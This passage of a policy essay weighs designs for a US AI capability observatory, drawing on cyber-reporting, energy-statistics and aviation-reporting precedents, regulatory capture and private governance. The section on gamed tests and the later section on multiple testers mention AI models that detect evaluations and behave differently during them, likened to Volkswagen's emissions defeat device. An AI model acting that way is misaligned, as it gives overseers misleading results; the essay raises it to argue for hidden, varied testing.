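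None of them has to do so yet. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House only on 1 October 2026. The rule was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), more than four and a half years after President Biden signed the Act in March 2022. If an AI law signed in January 2027 moved at the same speed, its final rule would still be under White House review in September 2031. At Alder's pace, a developer could train and release seven generations of models in that time.

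An AI law should move faster than the proposed cyber rule, because it might cover only ten companies. The cyber rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026), and many comments asked CISA to narrow it. A government shutdown also delayed the agency's public meetings. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported other problems at the agency in September.

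But the cyber law and the clinical trials law both stalled when an agency had to turn a broad duty into detailed rules. The final rule on trials took effect a decade after Congress passed the law. Congress could avoid some of this delay by listing a few items in the AI law itself, such as existing test results and the size of each training run, and requiring companies to hand them over from a fixed date even if the agency hadn't finished its rules.

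Voluntary sharing of cyber information has been fragile too, because it relies on legal protection that Congress has to renew. A separate law from 2015 protects companies from some liability when they share details of threats. It expired on 1 October 2025, and in November Congress revived it for less than three months, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. A year later, associations of infrastructure operators were asking for a ten-year renewal, Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

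### Energy and aviation

The Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics office, is probably the closest existing model for an observatory. Congress created it in 1977, after the 1973 oil crisis showed how much officials depended on the industry's own figures. The office can require companies to answer its surveys, but it has no power over prices or production. Refineries, pipelines and storage companies report every week, and the office publishes national totals about five days after the week ends. It generally keeps individual companies' weekly figures confidential. By law, its head can publish without other officials' approval.

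A compulsory series needn't drive out voluntary ones. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, still collects figures similar to the government's from companies that choose to take part, and usually publishes them a day earlier. Oil traders follow both but tend to treat the government's figures as the benchmark.

Oil is much easier to measure than AI capability, though, because everyone agrees on what a barrel is. The EIA can also publish a total for many companies without revealing any one company's figures, which an AI office often couldn't do with only five or ten companies.

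The EIA has also had trouble when it tried to measure something new quickly. In early 2024, it ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use under an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public comment. Miners sued, and a federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. By March, the EIA had dropped it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. If an observatory added compulsory questions whenever a new ability appeared, courts could block those too unless Congress had clearly authorised a faster procedure.

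The best evidence against compulsion comes from aviation. In December 1974, an airliner's crew misunderstood their clearance to land and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier, but other airlines had not heard about it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report such errors, but many didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports as a neutral party.

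Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics voluntarily report their mistakes and near misses to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. They are willing to describe their own errors because NASA can't punish them. NASA also removes their names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system has received well over a million reports, many about events that an inspector would never have discovered.

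It would be hard to build a system like this for AI companies. A pilot's report can stay anonymous among many thousands, but a report that a new model could break a certain kind of encryption might point to one of two or three developers. NASA also warns against using its reports to estimate how often something happens, because people choose what to report, and an observatory would need to make such estimates. Airlines also still have a legal duty to report accidents. A NASA-style system would suit individual engineers better than companies. An engineer who noticed a surprising ability, or a gap in the company's testing, could report it to a neutral body without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

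### Unclear definitions and gamed tests

Critics doubt that AI has a standard unit to count, as oil has the barrel. In its markup of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or self-improvement. The blueprint also never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all use the idea. The institute cites CIRCIA as a warning, because four years after the Act passed, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report. It also warns that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal methods exist, neither the state nor the federal system will work for a while.

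The warning about state laws is hard to answer, but much of what an observatory would collect doesn't depend on these definitions. A developer can report the size of a training run, or a model's score on a fixed test, without deciding whether a risk is severe. The institute itself considers public transparency reports the part of the blueprint closest to ready, because templates already exist. Governments began publishing national income figures while economists were still arguing about what to include, and some of those arguments continue. An office could likewise publish a provisional measure of research automation and improve it over the years, though it should wait much longer before attaching a penalty or a limit to that measure.

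Companies will also try to do well on any official test, by honest or dishonest means. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test. A model that can detect when it is being evaluated could give officials similarly misleading results, even if nobody at the company intended it.

Voluntary tests have this problem too. In April 2025, Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking, where it came second. The downloadable version was later ranked far lower. An official tester could demand the version that the company actually used and penalise a substitution, which the organisers of a public ranking can't do. But a test with legal consequences would also give companies more reason to cheat, so hidden tasks and unannounced checks would matter more. Having outsiders run different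 tests would also help. University researchers exposed Volkswagen's cars by measuring their emissions on ordinary roads, where the software didn't recognise a test.

### Capture

Dean Ball makes a broad case against a central AI regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that officials find it hard not to defer to companies that know much more than they do, even if nobody is corrupt. OpenAI's blueprint would increase this risk because CAISI would develop its measures of self-improvement with the companies it was measuring, and those measures would largely determine what counts as dangerous.

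The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that CAISI will need the companies' expertise. It suggests publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and giving CAISI the final say. Like ARI, it also wants rules on conflicts of interest and on staff moving between CAISI and the companies.

Voluntary testers aren't obviously harder to capture than a single compulsory body. A developer can now choose which outsiders see an unreleased model, so a tester who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. Cihon and colleagues see a risk of capture in both arrangements. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, but when there are many bodies, only powerful interests can afford to send people to all of them.

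Ball also worries about lobbyists from other industries. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may all lose work to AI, and a general regulator would give them one place to press for rules that slow AI down. This is a good objection to a licensing body but a weak one to an observatory, because a lawyers' association that wanted to keep AI out of legal work would gain little from changing how the observatory reported hacking scores.

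### Spies, trade secrets and free speech

A central store of sensitive filings would be an obvious target for spies. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, containing security plans and vulnerability assessments that chemical plants had submitted under federal rules. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data, but the breach shows that even a cybersecurity agency can't guarantee the safety of what companies give it.

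An observatory's staff could run tests on the developer's computers, so it wouldn't need to hold the model weights, which are the most valuable secret. Spreading the information among several testers would make any one theft less damaging, but it would also give spies more targets, some of them small charities with limited security budgets. The amount of sensitive data that officials copy probably matters more for security than the number of organizations doing the testing.

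Companies also worry about their own government revealing their secrets. A director at the technology industry group NetChoice said that the audits and data sharing in the draft Great American AI Act "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). American law offers some protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it promised to keep. This favours confidential filing, but secrecy can also hide gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer would choose what to remove from its public report and the annual audit wouldn't check those choices. It suggests giving a regulator the full version and appointing someone to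 settle disputes.

The First Amendment also limits what American governments can make companies say. Courts usually allow rules that require factual statements about a product. But in 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and other disputed content. An observatory would therefore find it easier to defend a demand for test scores and computing records than one for a company's opinion of how dangerous its model is. Confidential filings should also raise fewer objections than public statements, though companies could still challenge them.

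### Slow and brittle institutions

A slow office could hold up releases. If it had two testing teams, each model took one team two weeks, and six models arrived at once, the last two would be ready after six weeks, even though the office would have plenty of capacity in a quieter month. OpenAI's blueprint would let developers go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, while the Institute for Security and Technology suggests a short extension.

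That dispute matters much less to an observatory than to a body that must approve every model, because a measurement can still be useful after a release. The office could test Alder two weeks late without delaying its release, and it should already have the developer's own results.

In their study of international institutions, Cihon and colleagues raise the more general problem that large agreements take a long time to make. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26% cut in tariffs in eight months, but a later round among 125 countries took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Once created, a central body may fail to adapt when the problem changes, and a public failure could discredit better proposals. It may also survive without being very useful, which could be worse, because governments would have less reason to build something else.

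A national office would avoid most of the negotiating, but a single government instruction could stop it from publishing. In June, the administration reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports, and that was enough to stop them. UK AISI, METR and Epoch AI could carry on because they didn't answer to the same officials. A law like the EIA's could protect an observatory's right to publish, although legal independence has limits. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a disappointing jobs report.

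Separate bodies can also fail when no central authority manages their overlapping agreements. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which from 1987 encouraged industry to use hydrofluorocarbons, although they are powerful greenhouse gases. They don't think a central body is inevitably brittle, and they recommend modular designs, regular renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which rules expire unless lawmakers renew them.

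### Ball's private alternative

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to set standards for AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would audit its members every year, and members that met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models. The protection wouldn't cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers.

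Such bodies would compete for members, so developers might all choose the most lenient one. Ball's answer is that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection at once. This would give a careful company a reason to avoid negligent bodies. But the commission might hesitate to use this power if most of the industry had joined the same body.

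Ball's most relevant argument for an observatory is that companies may share more with a neutral private body than with a government that could use the information against them, much as pilots shared more with NASA than with their regulator. Companies also need an intermediary, because direct exchanges between competitors can raise antitrust concerns. Private bodies may also adopt new technology faster. Ball adds that Congress often underfunds agencies even when both parties support their work, as with the office that enforces export controls on AI chips. Philanthropists, by contrast, are keen to pay for AI governance.

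These are good reasons to use private testers, but the design would make a poor observatory. Because joining is optional, the leading developer could stay out. Competing bodies would use different standards, so their findings might be no easier to compare than today's system cards. The protection covers only misuse by others, so a company that kept Alder for its own use would gain almost nothing by joining. Ball designed the system to raise standards of care, not to track capabilities. Ball also lists giving models to the government for national security testing among the safeguards that a good system should encourage, so private certification could operate alongside compulsory reporting.

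### A compulsory core with independent testers

A mixed design could require developers to report a small set of facts and leave most of the investigation to outside groups. Every covered developer would list its important models, including internal ones, along with their training computation, results on common tests and a few figures on research automation. One office would collect and check this information. Accredited outside groups would get access to the same models and choose their own tests.

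The draft Great American AI Act divided the work differently, relying on private auditors licensed by CAISI. A lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that without federal staff to pursue violations, the measures would be "just words on paper". The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether the routine work needs private auditors. Governments usually use them when there are too many companies to examine directly, but there are only about five frontier developers. The institute's doubt seems justified for the common tests, where consistency matters most, though outsiders are more useful for finding what the official tests miss.

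Suppose the official tests and those of two outside groups each have a 30% chance of missing some dangerous ability. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. In practice the chance would be higher because their mistakes would overlap: a model that recognised one team's test might recognise the others' too. The groups would therefore need to use different methods, and accreditation shouldn't push them all towards the same one.

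Testing everything several times would also be a heavy burden. If five developers each produced four important versions a year, and five groups spent two weeks on each version, every group would be busy for 40 weeks a year. Assigning two groups to each version at random would reduce this to an average of 16 weeks and stop developers from choosing their testers. It would also limit the number of people with access to unreleased models.

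Outsiders could check both the observatory and the developers. The FDA doesn't publicly track who has broken the rules on clinical trials, so researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science do so in *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*. They can name the sponsors whose results are overdue because the trial register is public. An AI observatory could allow the same scrutiny without revealing secrets by publishing a list of which filings were due, which had arrived and which it had checked.

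The compulsory part would probably grow, because each new incident would give someone a reason to add a question and officials rarely have a strong reason to remove one. Congress could adapt the sunset clauses that Cihon and colleagues recommend, so that each question expired after three years unless the office could show that somebody had used it.
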